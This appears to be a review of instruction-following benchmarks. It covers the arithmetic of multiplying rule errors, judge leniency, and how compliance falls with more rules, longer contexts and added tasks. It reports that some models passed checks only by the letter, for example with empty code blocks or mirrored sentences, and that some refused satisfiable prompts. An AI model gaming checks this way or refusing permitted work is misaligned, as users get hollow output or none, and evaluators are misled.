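# Instruction-following failures of frontier AI models with many rules, long contexts and long conversations

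## What the tests measure, and how errors on single rules multiply

Instruction following is the ability of a large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to produce a response that meets a person's requirements. A request usually names a task and adds conditions, such as "Write a product description in under 100 words, with no exclamation marks." Researchers call each condition a constraint, and this report also calls it a rule. Frontier models, the strongest on the market, handle one simple rule in a short exchange well. They fail more often when there are many rules, when a lot of text separates a rule from the place where it applies, and when a rule has to hold through a long conversation.

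A shop owner might have twelve rules for product descriptions, such as British spelling, the warranty in the second sentence, no superlatives, and prices without decimals. Each rule is easy to follow, but the owner has to send back any description that breaks even one. An owner with twelve rules will therefore send back far more descriptions than an owner with two.

Distance between an instruction and the answer causes a different problem. Suppose a tenant starts a request with "give every sum in euros", pastes in a 200-page lease and two years of correspondence, and asks the question at the very end. Tens of thousands of tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads and writes) now separate the instruction from the answer. All of this text has to fit into the context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can take into account at once. When a session outgrows the window, the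 software around the model may replace the earlier parts with a summary, a step called compaction. The model can then no longer see any instruction that the summary leaves out.

An airline's chat assistant also has to follow rules throughout a long conversation. Its developers put these rules in a system prompt, a text placed before the conversation that should govern every reply. The assistant must stay formal, never promise a refund, and end each message with a link to the complaints form. These are standing rules, which the developers give once and expect to hold until somebody withdraws them. A customer then talks to the assistant for forty turns about lost luggage, a missed connection and the weather, and nobody repeats the rules. If the assistant promises a refund, the airline may not find out until the customer asks for the money.

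### From preferred answers to counted rules

Developers had to train language models to follow instructions. GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, had learned to continue text from the internet, and it often treated a request as text to continue. It responded to a French prompt for a story about a frog in ancient Greece with three more story prompts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports this example and describes a way to change the behaviour. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers for the model to imitate, then ranked competing answers. The researchers trained a second model to predict those rankings and used its predictions as the reward in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards outputs with a higher reward. The contractors preferred the output of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter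 model, InstructGPT, to that of GPT-3, which had over a hundred times as many parameters. This kind of training is now called post-training. It comes after the initial pretraining on large amounts of text and shapes behaviour through example responses and reinforcement learning.

The InstructGPT result is based mainly on which answers people preferred, and a preferred answer can still break a rule. Ouyang and colleagues also had contractors mark whether each response satisfied the explicit constraints in its prompt, and InstructGPT also did better than GPT-3 on this measure. But they reported that the model still made "simple mistakes", including doing worse on instructions with several explicit constraints, such as a request for ten films made in the 1930s and set in France. Models trained with this method have therefore had difficulty with many rules since it was introduced.

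Systematic counting began a year later, when *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a set of 541 prompts. Each adds one to three rules to a base prompt, drawn from 25 types that a program can verify. *FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) keeps the underlying task and adds one constraint per level, up to five. "Recommend 5 films to me" becomes a request for five Chinese films, then for five Chinese films released before 1990. FollowBench also includes rules about style and situation that code cannot easily verify, such as answering in the manner of Shakespeare. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) still reports results on both tests, alongside IFBench, a harder successor to IFEval from 2025 with 58 types of constraint.

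### Two scores for the same responses

Suppose a test collects *m* responses, each subject to *k* rules. Write $s_{ij}=1$ if response *i* meets rule *j*, and $s_{ij}=0$ if it does not. The per-rule score is the share of individual rules that the responses meet:

$$\text{per-rule score}=\frac{1}{mk}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{k}s_{ij}$$

The all-rules score is the share of responses that meet every rule in force:

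$$\text{all-rules score}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\prod_{j=1}^{k}s_{ij}$$

The second formula multiplies a response's scores on the individual rules, so breaking one rule reduces the score for the whole response to zero. If ten responses to a ten-rule prompt each break exactly one rule, the per-rule score is 90% and the all-rules score is 0%. Zhou and colleagues call these scores instruction-level and prompt-level accuracy, while Jiang and colleagues call them soft and hard satisfaction rates.

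Which score is better depends on how much harm one broken rule does. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, argues that the all-rules score is better because in practice all the constraints must hold at once. That is clearly right for a data file that another program has to read, since one missing bracket makes the file useless. It is less obvious for a letter with one sentence too many, where the per-rule score is closer to what the recipient cares about.

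### Who decides whether a response complied

A program check is deterministic code, so the same response always gets the same verdict. For "at least 25 sentences" it splits the response into sentences and counts them, and for a forbidden word it searches the text for that string. Such checks can be too literal. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an email that must end with "P.S. I do like the cake". If a model puts the sentence in bold, it adds invisible formatting marks, and a plain string comparison reports a failure. They therefore calculate both a strict score and a loose one. The loose check removes the formatting marks, the first line or the last line, in every combination, and accepts the response if any version passes. An opening such as "Sure, here it is" then no longer causes a failure, but an overlong answer can also meet a word limit once a line is removed. GPT-4's all-rules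 score in November 2023 was 76.9% under the strict check and 79.3% under the loose one. Its strict per-rule score was 83.6%.

Such code can't check tone, relevance or tact. For these, researchers use a judge model, a language model that reads the prompt and the response and decides whether each constraint holds. Jiang and colleagues compared their judge, a version of GPT-4, with three human experts on 100 sampled cases. It agreed with the experts' majority verdict 88% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 85% of the time. Agreement depended on the judge's prompt, falling to 79% when the researchers left out the history of how the constraints had accumulated, and to 67% when they used a generic prompt for rating the quality of an answer. The same version of GPT-4 was also one of the models being tested and scored highest, which raises the concern that it favored its own answers.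 *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026), a review and experiment on how models behave under load, cites a 2024 test in which GPT-4o gave higher marks to GPT-4o's answers and Gemini to Gemini's.

A lenient judge can greatly inflate scores on prompts with many rules, as a comparison on rules that a program can also check shows. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) extended IFEval to as many as ten compatible rules per prompt and scored the responses once by program and once with GPT-4o as the judge. With five rules, 57.4% of responses followed every rule according to the program and 81.5% according to GPT-4o. With ten rules, the figures were 21.3% and 65.7%. The ten-rule scores correspond to success rates of about 86% and 96% per rule (their tenth roots), so leniency of about ten percentage points on each rule is enough to triple the score for the whole response.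 A judge of this quality can be good enough for ranking essays and still hide most of the decline in scores as rules are added.

### The arithmetic of many rules

Those roots rely on a simple model. Let a model meet each of *k* rules with probability *p*, and assume that success on one rule carries no information about success on the others. The probability that the response meets all of them is then the product of *k* equal factors:

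$$P(\text{all }k\text{ rules})=p^{k}$$

With *p* = 0.95 and ten rules, this comes to about 60%, so a model that follows each rule 95% of the time still breaks at least one rule in about 40% of responses. With *p* = 0.99, the figure is about 90% for ten rules but only 37% for a hundred. Commercial systems need models to follow dozens or even hundreds of instructions at once, according to *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, the paper behind the 2025 benchmark IFScale.

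It helps to compress all this into one number per model. The half-success point is the smallest number of simultaneous constraints at which the all-rules score falls below 50%. Setting $p^{k}=\tfrac12$ and taking logarithms gives

$$k=\frac{\ln 2}{-\ln p}$$

Now write *e* = 1 − *p* for the error rate on a single rule. When *e* is small, −ln(1 − *e*) is very nearly *e*, and since ln 2 is about 0.69,

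$$k\approx\frac{0.69}{e}$$

Halving the error rate therefore doubles the number of rules that a model can carry at even odds.

| Success on each rule | 5 rules | 10 rules | 50 rules | 100 rules | Half-success point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | 7 rules |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% | 14 rules |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 61% | 37% | 69 rules |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 95% | 90% | 693 rules |

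Raising accuracy on each rule from 99% to 99.9% barely changes the score on a test with one rule per prompt, but it multiplies by ten the number of rules at which a model has an even chance of following them all. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) similarly argues that once accuracy on single steps passes a high threshold, small gains in that accuracy let a model complete much longer tasks. The paper also notes that real models' accuracy varies from step to step and that they sometimes correct their own mistakes. Both caveats apply to rules as well.

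When *r* rules must hold on each of *t* turns, there are *r* × *t* occasions for a breach, and the exponent becomes *rt*. Three rules over 50 turns make 150 occasions. If the model follows each rule 99% of the time, it has about a 22% chance of completing the conversation without a breach, and at 99.9% the chance is about 86%. With three rules at 99%, the chance of no breach drops below one half at the 23rd turn. The airline from the beginning would see an average of 1.5 breaches per 50-turn conversation at 99%. The probabilities of no breach assume that turns are independent, which needs to be tested by experiment. A model may imitate its own earlier breach, which makes further breaches more likely, or a user may complain and so remind the model of the rule.

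### Where the product rule holds

The formula assumes a constant *p* and independent errors. Harada and colleagues tested both assumptions on six models, the newest from 2024, and the second held up much better than the first. They predicted the all-rules score by multiplying the success rates for the individual rules, then compared it with the actual score on held-out prompts. With rates measured in single-rule prompts, the prediction for ten rules was off by 34 percentage points on average. The average error fell to 2 points when the rates came from prompts that also contained nine other rules.

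GPT-4o's results explain the 34-point shortfall. By Kutomanov's reading of the data, it followed a rule 94% of the time when the rule was given alone and 85% of the time when it was given with nine others. Multiplying ten factors of 0.94 gives 54%, while ten factors of 0.85 give 20%, close to the measured all-rules score of 21%. For these rules, independence is thus a fair approximation at a given load, but *p* falls as rules are added. Some rules suffer much more than others. In a companion test on Python code, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept its lines within a maximum length 97% of the time when that was the only style rule, but 2% of the time when there were five others. A half-success point calculated from single-rule tests is therefore best read as an upper limit. *SWE-IF* (2025), a test of coding instructions, is consistent with this. Its best models stay below 90% on one instruction, and most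 of the advanced models fall below 50% with three or more, whereas three factors of 0.9 would still give 73%. Determining how steeply *p* falls with load, and along what curve, takes program-checked experiments with more rules.

Rules that apply to the same text may not fail independently. For example, a wrong number of sentences breaks every rule that refers to sentences. The phi coefficient measures this coupling and is 0 when two failures are unrelated and 1 when they always coincide. Vasileva calculated it for 601 pairs of rules across 15 models and found a mean of 0.067, close to independence. Positive coupling raises the all-rules score above $p^{k}$. With ten rules at 95% each, the all-rules score must fall between 50%, if no two errors ever occur in the same response, and 95%, if they always do. Independence gives 60%.

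Kutomanov raises a more basic objection, that each added requirement makes the task itself harder by narrowing the set of texts that satisfy the others. Writing five paragraphs is easy, and so is keeping a text to 20 words, but doing both is nearly impossible. Zhou and colleagues removed such combinations from IFEval, but compatible rules still interfere with each other. One of Vasileva's sample prompts calls for a short essay on renewable energy without the letter "e", in exactly three paragraphs of at least two sentences each, with no word longer than eight characters, and with the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind". Such an essay exists, but for people and models alike it is harder to write than four separate essays that follow one rule each. A falling score may therefore reflect a harder task as well as a limit of the model, and the two are difficult to separate with ordinary writing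 rules. Kutomanov's remedy is to have the model swap one word for another in a nonsense text, where no rule affects any other.

### Why averages mislead

Published results often pool several models, and the product rule does not survive pooling. Imagine two models, one that meets each rule 90% of the time and one that manages 10%. Their average per-rule score is 50%, and a reader who raises 0.5 to the eighth power will expect an all-rules score of 0.4% at eight rules. The real average is

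$$\frac{0.9^{8}+0.1^{8}}{2}\approx 21.5\%$$

Nearly all of it comes from the better model. The general reason is that $p^{k}$ is a convex function of *p* for *k* greater than 1, so the average of the powers is never less than the power of the average.

Over 15 models, with eight rules and program checks throughout, Vasileva reports a per-rule score of 40.7% and an all-rules score of 5.7%. Vasileva attributes the low all-rules score to multiplying the per-rule rates, but 0.407 to the eighth power is about 0.08%, some 75 times too low. The product is too low because the models differ widely, from GPT-5.5, with a per-rule score of 79.8% across all loads, to Kimi K2.6 at 15.5%, and a few strong models supply most of the flawless responses. Averaging over types of rule that differ in difficulty has a similar effect. On FollowBench's fifth level, which averages over several such types, the November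 2023 version of GPT-4 had a per-rule score of 72.3% and an all-rules score of 61.9%, whereas 0.723 to the fifth power is about 20%. The two scores also imply that responses with any failure missed, on average, between three and four of their five constraints, so GPT-4's failures in that test tended to occur together in the same responses.

Differences in difficulty between rules in a single prompt have the opposite effect, making the chance of following all of them lower than their average success rate suggests. If a model follows each of nine rules 99% of the time and a tenth 50% of the time, independently, its average is 94.1%. Raising that average to the tenth power gives 54%, but the true chance of following all ten rules is 46%. Comparisons between models are therefore safest when they report both the per-rule score and the whole-prompt score for each model separately, on the same rules.

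### The question

A model with any chance of breaking each rule will almost certainly break at least one in a long enough list, so a low all-rules score does not by itself show that the model disregards what people ask of it. It matters more whether the error rate on each rule keeps falling under realistic load, and what makes it fall. Scale, meaning model size and training compute, may reduce it. Post-training may also reduce it, and Ouyang and colleagues judged in 2022 that post-training had done more for helpfulness than a hundredfold increase in size. Reasoning before answering may help too. In tests by Harada and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, followed multiple rules better than DeepSeek-V3, which does not. A new release often changes all of these at once, and people tend to call the whole package scale. Are the present failures gaps in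 capability that larger and newer models are closing, or does following instructions depend on something that size and compute alone do not provide?

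## Many rules in one prompt: experiments checked by program

Harada and colleagues tested at most ten rules, mostly on models from 2024. In August 2026 Vasileva published a larger test, Constraint Saturation Evaluation (CSE), which gives 15 models between one and twelve rules at once. The rules are of 36 types, and a program scores them all. Some are familiar writing rules, such as a fixed number of paragraphs or a forbidden word. Others are more like puzzles, such as requiring that the word counts of the sentences read the same forwards and backwards, or that each sentence start with the last word of the one before.

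A prompt names a topic and then states its rules in plain sentences, in random order. Vasileva's sample prompt, described earlier, has four rules and asks for an essay on renewable energy without the letter "e". A version with eight rules could also forbid digits, the word "fossil" and repeated two-word sequences, and require every sentence to end with a different word. Vasileva says the scored prompts ban letters less common than "e", so they are somewhat easier than the sample. The model puts its final answer between two tags, and the program scores only that text.

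Before the test, another program rejects combinations of rules that no text could satisfy, such as a limit of 50 words together with six sentences of at least ten words each. It rejects about 32% of four-rule combinations and 98% of twelve-rule combinations. The prompts with many rules therefore come from the small share of combinations whose rules are compatible, which matters for several of the results below.

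### How steeply the scores fall

Averaged over the 15 models, the per-rule score for a prompt with *k* rules follows a simple curve:

$$\text{per-rule score}(k)\approx 72.0\%\times 0.922^{\,k-1}$$

Each additional rule lowers the average success rate on a single rule to about 92% of its previous level. Vasileva fitted this curve to prompts with one to eight rules, and it predicted the scores for nine to twelve rules with an average error of 0.2 percentage points. The scores given earlier for eight rules, 40.7% per rule and 5.7% for all eight together, come from the same data. With eleven or more rules, fewer than 2% of responses followed every rule.

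The curve fits the average well but individual models badly. For individual models, the factor that replaces 0.922 ranges from 0.721 for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 0.977 for Claude 4.7 Opus. Even a model's own factor may not predict its results on longer lists. GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the test, loses 2.7% of its score with each added rule up to eight. At that rate it would meet about 73% of the rules in a prompt with twelve, but it met only 53%, so its error rate on each rule rises faster as the list gets longer.

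The table shows seven of the fifteen models. The last column is calculated from Vasileva's data. It shows where each model's per-rule score at a given load, raised to the power of the number of rules, drops below one half.

| Model | Per-rule score, one rule | Per-rule score, eight rules | Half-success point, measured | Half-success point if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 80.2% | 7 | 6 |
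| Claude 4.7 Opus | 78.9% | 66.3% | 6 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 30.2% | 4 | 3 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 80.3% | 50.2% | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 68.4% | 23.3% | 2 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.4% | 43.0% | 2 | 2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 48.4% | 14.7% | 1 | 1 |

Twelve of the fifteen models have a half-success point of three rules or lower. Vasileva's conclusion that reliable instruction following breaks down beyond five or six rules therefore fits only the top two models, and only if following every rule in half of responses counts as reliable. For a 90% target, the paper suggests that GPT-5.5 can follow about six rules. That cannot be right, because its per-rule score with six rules is 85.8%, and the all-rules score cannot exceed the per-rule score. Two or three rules is more realistic.

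### Whether failures are independent

Vasileva concludes that failures on different rules are nearly independent, so that the chance of a flawless response is roughly the product of the single rates. For the pooled scores, as noted earlier, that product comes out far too low, partly because the pool mixes unequal models. The paper's data show how much this mixing explains. Raising each model's own per-rule score at eight rules to the eighth power and then averaging gives

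$$\frac{0.802^{8}+0.663^{8}+\dots+0.147^{8}}{15}\approx 1.5\%$$

GPT-5.5 alone contributes three quarters of this. Accounting for differences between models raises the prediction from 0.08% to 1.5%, which leaves about four of the 5.7 percentage points unexplained.

When rules of unequal difficulty enter prompts at random, the average product of their success rates can't exceed the average rate raised to the power of the number of rules (Maclaurin's inequality). Differences between prompts can therefore raise the predicted success rate above that limit only if easy rules tend to land in the same prompt. This probably happens to some extent, since the compatibility program rejects 82% of the combinations of eight. But when Vasileva multiplied the success rates of the particular rules in each prompt, the prediction was also about four points too low at eight rules. The same calculation is 26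 points too low for prompts with a single rule, where there is nothing to multiply, presumably because it uses rates averaged over all loads. This flaw has little effect at eight rules, where the average rate is close to the actual one.

Most of the remainder probably comes from rules failing together. The mean correlation between two rules is only 0.067, but eight rules make 28 pairs. If every pair in every model had that correlation, the average would be about 2.7% instead of 1.5% under the beta-binomial distribution, a standard model of correlated successes. Vasileva's figure for each pair is also a median over models, which hides the models that tend to break many rules in the same response. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the satisfiable prompts that they failed, and a refusal breaks many rules at once. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the answer tags in only 47% of its responses. In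 the others, the program scored the full text, including any reasoning the model had written out, and many rules failed together.

The table above shows the effect on individual models. If failures were independent, Claude 4.7 Opus would drop below one half at four rules, but it gets to six. Multiplying the single-rule rates therefore underestimates how often the strongest models follow every rule. It also suggests that some of the failures in CSE are responses that went wrong altogether, rather than cases where a model missed one rule among many.

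Whether failures are independent also depends on the kind of task. In an earlier version of the work, for the machine-learning conference ICML, Vasileva had ten image-reading models make selections from generated scenes under up to eight rules. The mean correlation between failures was 0.89, because a model that misread the scene broke nearly every rule that referred to it.

### Why counts fail before words

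When each rule was given alone, the models wrote the exact number of paragraphs 100% of the time and included the required words 98% of the time. Averaged over all the numbers of rules tested, they followed the paragraph rule 40% of the time, the required-words rule 80%, and a rule forbidding a word 90%. Vasileva estimates that each added rule lowers scores, relative to their original level, twice as much for rules about structure and order as for rules about particular words and letters.

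Some of the difference arises because these models write one token at a time and can't go back to change earlier text. A model can include the word "solar" wherever it fits, and that rule then stays satisfied whatever follows. A count can change until the last sentence, and many other rules interfere with it. For example, an acrostic needs as many sentences as its word has letters, and a minimum number of words per sentence raises the total word count.

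Vasileva supports a similar explanation with a second score that gives credit for near misses. A 48-word response to a rule requiring 50 words scores 0.96 but still fails. For the rule that no word may occur twice, the average credit is 78.6% and the pass rate is 28.4%. For a rule requiring a data structure that describes a scene, the two figures are almost identical. When the gap between a rule's credit and pass rate is large, its pass rate tends to fall faster as more rules are added (correlation −0.58). Vasileva takes the gap as a sign that the model has understood the rule but can't keep to it throughout the response.

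One problem with this reading is that a check that scores responses only as right or wrong can't produce a gap, so the measure partly reflects how the programmer wrote the check. The ban on a letter also fits the reading poorly. It requires attention at every word and has one of the largest gaps, 49 points, but with eight or more rules it kept 95% of its single-rule score. When models did break it in the text itself, 71% of the violations came in the first fifth of the response, which looks more like an unlucky opening than a rule that fades as the text goes on.

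The ranking of the categories also changed between versions. In the ICML version, which tested 14 models on 30 types of rule, compliance declined fastest for rules about relations between items, at 2.4 times the rate for rules about words. A rule's difficulty when given alone was unrelated to its decline. In the later version, compliance declined fastest for rules about structure and order, and a rule's difficulty when given alone was related to its decline. Compliance declined least for rules about words in both versions, which makes that finding more reliable.

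### Passing without doing what was asked

One rule in CSE requires a set number of fenced code blocks, the framed boxes in which chat programs display code. Of the responses that passed, 82.4% contained empty blocks. The share ranged from 50.7% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet to 100% for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. Vasileva describes the check as requiring non-empty blocks, but the program evidently accepted empty ones.

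An empty code block satisfies the letter of the rule but not the purpose such a rule would normally have. It is less clear how much this reveals about the models, since a short essay on renewable energy has no need for three code blocks, and leaving them empty is a reasonable way to handle a pointless demand. However, the high score for this rule is very little evidence that the models would supply useful code when a user needs it.

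Scoring on the rule for mirrored word counts also rewards the model that makes less of an attempt to write a proper text. Given a prompt for seven sentences under this rule, Claude 4.7 Opus drafted sentences, counted their words, found errors and revised. Its final sentences had 8, 9, 12, 20, 12, 10 and 9 words, so it failed because two of the three pairs were off by one. Llama 3.1 405B passed by writing three sentences and a middle one, then repeating the first three in reverse order. Llama used this trick in 83% of its passes on the rule, compared with at most 8% for the Claude models.

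Vasileva also wrote 444 prompts with contradictory rules, such as a ban on the letter "e" and a requirement to use the word "telephone". All fifteen models made similar choices about which rule to follow. When a prompt required words that contained a banned letter, they included the words in 73% to 100% of cases and kept to the ban in at most 7%. When one rule banned digits and another required numbers, they followed the ban. The results for required words and banned letters hardly changed when the prompt included up to six more rules.

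### Second attempts and room to write

Telling models to plan before writing produced no consistent gain, though it should have helped if they lose track of rules because they start writing too early. Vasileva tested the instruction on Claude 4.7 Opus, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro against a control with the same token limit but no instruction to plan. GPT-5.5's half-success point fell from eight to seven. Claude 4.7 Opus and GPT-5.5 wrote a plan every time, so ignoring the instruction doesn't explain their lack of benefit.

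Having the models check and revise their own responses helped DeepSeek, the weakest of the three, most. Its all-rules score rose by 11.5 percentage points and GPT-5.5's by 3.7, while Claude 4.7 Opus did not improve. In a third experiment, three other models each wrote five responses to every prompt, and a prompt counted as passed if any of the five followed every rule. This raised Claude 4.6 Opus's half-success point from three rules to five. Overall, self-correction and retries let models follow one or two more rules. Retries also need a reliable way to pick out the good response, and tact is harder to check than word count.

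Retrying helped less than it would have if each attempt were independent. A model with a 20% chance of a flawless response would succeed at least once in five independent attempts 67% of the time. By this calculation, the three models should have gained up to 51 to 54 percentage points, but their largest gains were 22 to 24. The five responses were almost always different, yet they tended to fail together. Whether a model can satisfy a given prompt therefore seems to be largely determined before it starts writing, and failures seem less random than the calculation assumes.

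Raising the token limit had a larger effect than planning. When DeepSeek V4 Pro had the control condition's larger limit, with no other change, its half-success point rose from three to five. Claude 4.7 Opus ranked tenth of the fifteen models with a limit of 4,096 tokens and second with 16,384. Models that write out their reasoning can use up the limit before they reach the answer. The published ranking uses the larger limit for Claude 4.7 Opus and the smaller one for all the others, so the comparison is unfair. DeepSeek in particular would probably have placed higher with equal limits. Vasileva also excluded the 397 prompts, about 9% of the total, for which Claude 4.7 Opus returned no usable answer because of a safety filter or a technical error.

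### When the checker is wrong

Program checks avoid the leniency of judge models, but they also make mistakes. Vasileva audited a version of the test with 30 types of rule and found that checking errors caused 10.2% of the reported failures. In the most common kind of error, a model would write an entire essay without the letter "j", then fail because it added a note saying that it had avoided the letter "j". Such notes accounted for 78% of GPT-5.4 Pro's failures on banned letters in that version. Scoring only the text between the answer tags removes most of these errors. In the final version, the program still rejects some correct solutions to ordering puzzles because it can't read every list format that a model may use. These rejections made up about 27% of the failures that Vasileva sampled.

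Vasileva found the later errors by having Claude Opus 4.6 re-examine responses that had narrowly failed one rule. A person then confirmed or dismissed each of the model's objections. Model judges do much worse when they decide alone whether a response meets a whole list of rules. In the comparison by Harada and colleagues, for example, GPT-4o was lenient. Between five and ten rules, the all-rules score fell by 36 points when the program scored the responses, but by only 16 when GPT-4o did. Newer judges may be better, but part of the difficulty is inherent, since a judge of ten rules has to keep track of all ten itself.

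In the rest of that study, Harada and colleagues gave each of 216 writing tasks one to ten rules drawn from 15 compatible types, so that only the number of rules changed. The scores of all ten models they tested, released in 2024 and early 2025, fell steadily as rules were added. IFEval and FollowBench show this effect less clearly. In IFEval, prompts with one rule and prompts with three also contain different tasks. FollowBench has only 17 prompts per number of rules in its mixed category, where models sometimes score better with more rules than with fewer. For code, Harada and colleagues added up to six style rules to each of 500 small Python problems. The share of programs that worked stayed fairly stable, while the share that followed every style rule fell.

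The decline was regular enough to predict. A logistic regression using only the number of rules estimated the all-rules score to within about ten percentage points, including for combinations not in its training data. When trained on prompts with up to nine rules, it predicted the scores for ten rules with an average error of three points. About 500 test prompts were enough for this. A company could therefore estimate how well its own model will follow a longer rule list before writing it, as long as the new rules resemble the old ones.

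### Longer lists of easier rules

Few people need sentences with mirrored word counts, and Vasileva describes the longest prompts in CSE as a stress test. She says deployed systems typically combine two to six broad requirements, many of them about tone or content, which CSE leaves out. A half-success point of seven therefore can't be applied to an ordinary style guide.

*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026), a July preprint, tested much longer lists of much simpler rules. Five models wrote short essays with 10 to 160 rules in the prompt. Five rules were always the same: a word-count range, the number of paragraphs, the first word, the closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. Each of the others required or banned a particular word. The table gives the all-rules scores, each based on 160 responses.

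| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

With these rules, the half-success point is between 20 and 40 rules for the two Claude models and Gemini, and between 10 and 20 for the two Qwen models, which ran with reasoning switched off. These figures are several times higher than those for most models in CSE, so a half-success point is hard to interpret without a description of the rules used.

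The decline is still much steeper than a constant error rate would produce. Claude Sonnet 5 followed every rule in a ten-rule prompt 93.8% of the time. At the same error rate, it would follow all eighty rules 60% of the time (0.938 to the eighth power), but it never did. The true discrepancy is larger, because the mix of rules gets easier as the list grows. Structural rules, which are harder, make up half of the ten-rule prompt but only five of the eighty rules in the longer one. However, a short essay is harder to write when it must include dozens of required words, so some of the decline is due to the task itself.

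Eliav mainly tested how the presentation of rules affects compliance. Eliav gave the models each list as a formatted list with headings, as plain lines, as running prose and as a table, either in the system prompt or in the user's message. No format or placement prevented the collapse at eighty rules. Per-rule scores for formatted lists and plain lines usually differed by a point or two, and neither was consistently better, although Qwen 35B scored 4.8 points higher with plain lines at 160 rules. The exception was Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose per-rule score with forty rules was 18 percentage points lower for prose than for plain lines. Many of the affected responses contained no essay, only a fragment of what looked like the model's internal checking of the rules.

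With 160 rules, the effect of moving the list from the system prompt to the user's message varied by model. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 6.6 points, Gemini 3.5 Flash lost 8.7, and Claude Sonnet 5 showed no clear change. The position is therefore worth testing, but these results don't show developers which one to choose. Each combination of model, length, format and position rests on only 20 responses, and the preprint has not been peer-reviewed.

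No rule affects any other in Kutomanov's word-swapping task, which removes the doubt about crowded essays. Each occurrence of a listed word in the nonsense text is a separate test with one correct result. A model's capacity is the largest number of rules at which it still makes a given share of the replacements correctly. The only model measured so far is GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. With the share set at 95%, its capacity is about 37 or 38 rules, but only 18 or 19 when every word of the text needs replacing.

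These numbers are not half-success points. At 95% accuracy per replacement, a text in which each of 37 rules applies once would be error-free only 15% of the time, if errors are independent. The experiment adds evidence that accuracy falls as the number of rules grows, even when the rules can't interfere with each other. So at least for this model, the decline isn't only a side effect of writing tasks becoming more awkward. The experiment tested a single older model, so it's unclear whether the same holds for current ones.

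### A rule and a second task

People usually give a model rules along with a task, such as solving a problem or summarizing a report. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) tested whether working on the task makes a model less likely to follow the rules. The idea comes from research on prospective memory, the human ability to remember to do something later, which suffers when people are busy. Mittal took 90 IFEval prompts, each with a writing task and a formatting rule, and appended a second task, such as a trivia question, a news article to summarize or one to five arithmetic problems. A program checked whether the response followed the rule and, for most tasks, whether the answer was correct.

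The three models, o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and the older Llama-3.3-70B, had compliance of 86% to 89% when given the writing prompts alone. Attaching five arithmetic problems lowered compliance to between 67% and 72%. The decline was not steady, since DeepSeek and Llama did better with three problems than with one. Attaching a single trivia question lowered compliance by one to six points.

A different layout brought compliance back to between 90% and 100%. Mittal put the rule first, under a heading that called it important, and ended the prompt with "Remember to follow ALL of my formatting instructions above." Mittal attributes the gain to the rule's greater prominence, but the new layout also dropped the original writing task, leaving the model with one task instead of two. That may be why compliance was often higher than in the prompts without any added task. This comparison doesn't show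 how much of the gain came from the reminder itself.

Mittal also found that adding a formatting rule made models less accurate at the task itself. On single arithmetic problems, o4-mini's accuracy fell from 93.3% to 85.9%, DeepSeek's from 87.8% to 84.4% and Llama's from 94.4% to 83.3%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by about six to ten points. Mittal reports a much larger fall in arithmetic for o4-mini, from 93% to 27%, but that figure compares one problem without a rule to three problems with one. Harada and colleagues, by contrast, found that style rules left the correctness of short programs largely unaffected.

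Rules about the end of the response suffered most. When DeepSeek also had to solve one arithmetic problem, its compliance with a required closing phrase dropped by 50 percentage points, while its compliance with bans on certain words did not change. Each type of rule had only six prompts, so the pattern is more reliable than the exact figures. Mittal's explanation is that a ban applies at every word, whereas a closing phrase is due only after hundreds of tokens on other matters. The prompts also allow a simpler explanation. A model told to end a letter with a certain phrase and then solve a problem may finish the letter correctly and put the solution underneath. The program would record this as a failure because it looks for the phrase at the end of the whole response, even though the letter ends as requested.

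## Early instructions in long inputs and long answers

In Mittal's prompts, at most a few problems or a news article separated a rule from the place where it applied. In a long document or working session, the gap can be hundreds of times larger, and it can cause a model to break the rule in three ways. A long text may come between the rule and the start of the reply, as with the tenant's lease. The reply may run to thousands of words, so that the model must apply a rule about section 40 long after reading it. Or compaction may remove the rule from the model's context, after which the model will comply only by chance or because it already tends to act that way.

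### How a model divides its attention

Before writing each token, a language model compares its current position with every earlier token and gives each one a score. A function called softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to one. If the instruction is a single token with score $s^*$ and the other tokens have scores $s_j$, the instruction's share is

$$a^*=\frac{e^{s^*}}{e^{s^*}+\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

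If every irrelevant token scores 10 points below the instruction, the instruction gets 96% of the attention among 1,000 such tokens, 41% among 32,000 and 18% among 100,000. On its own, a single competing token with the same score as the instruction would halve the instruction's share, as would about 22,000 irrelevant tokens. The gap of 10 is arbitrary, and real models combine many such calculations, but the formula shows why the content of the added text can matter more than its length.

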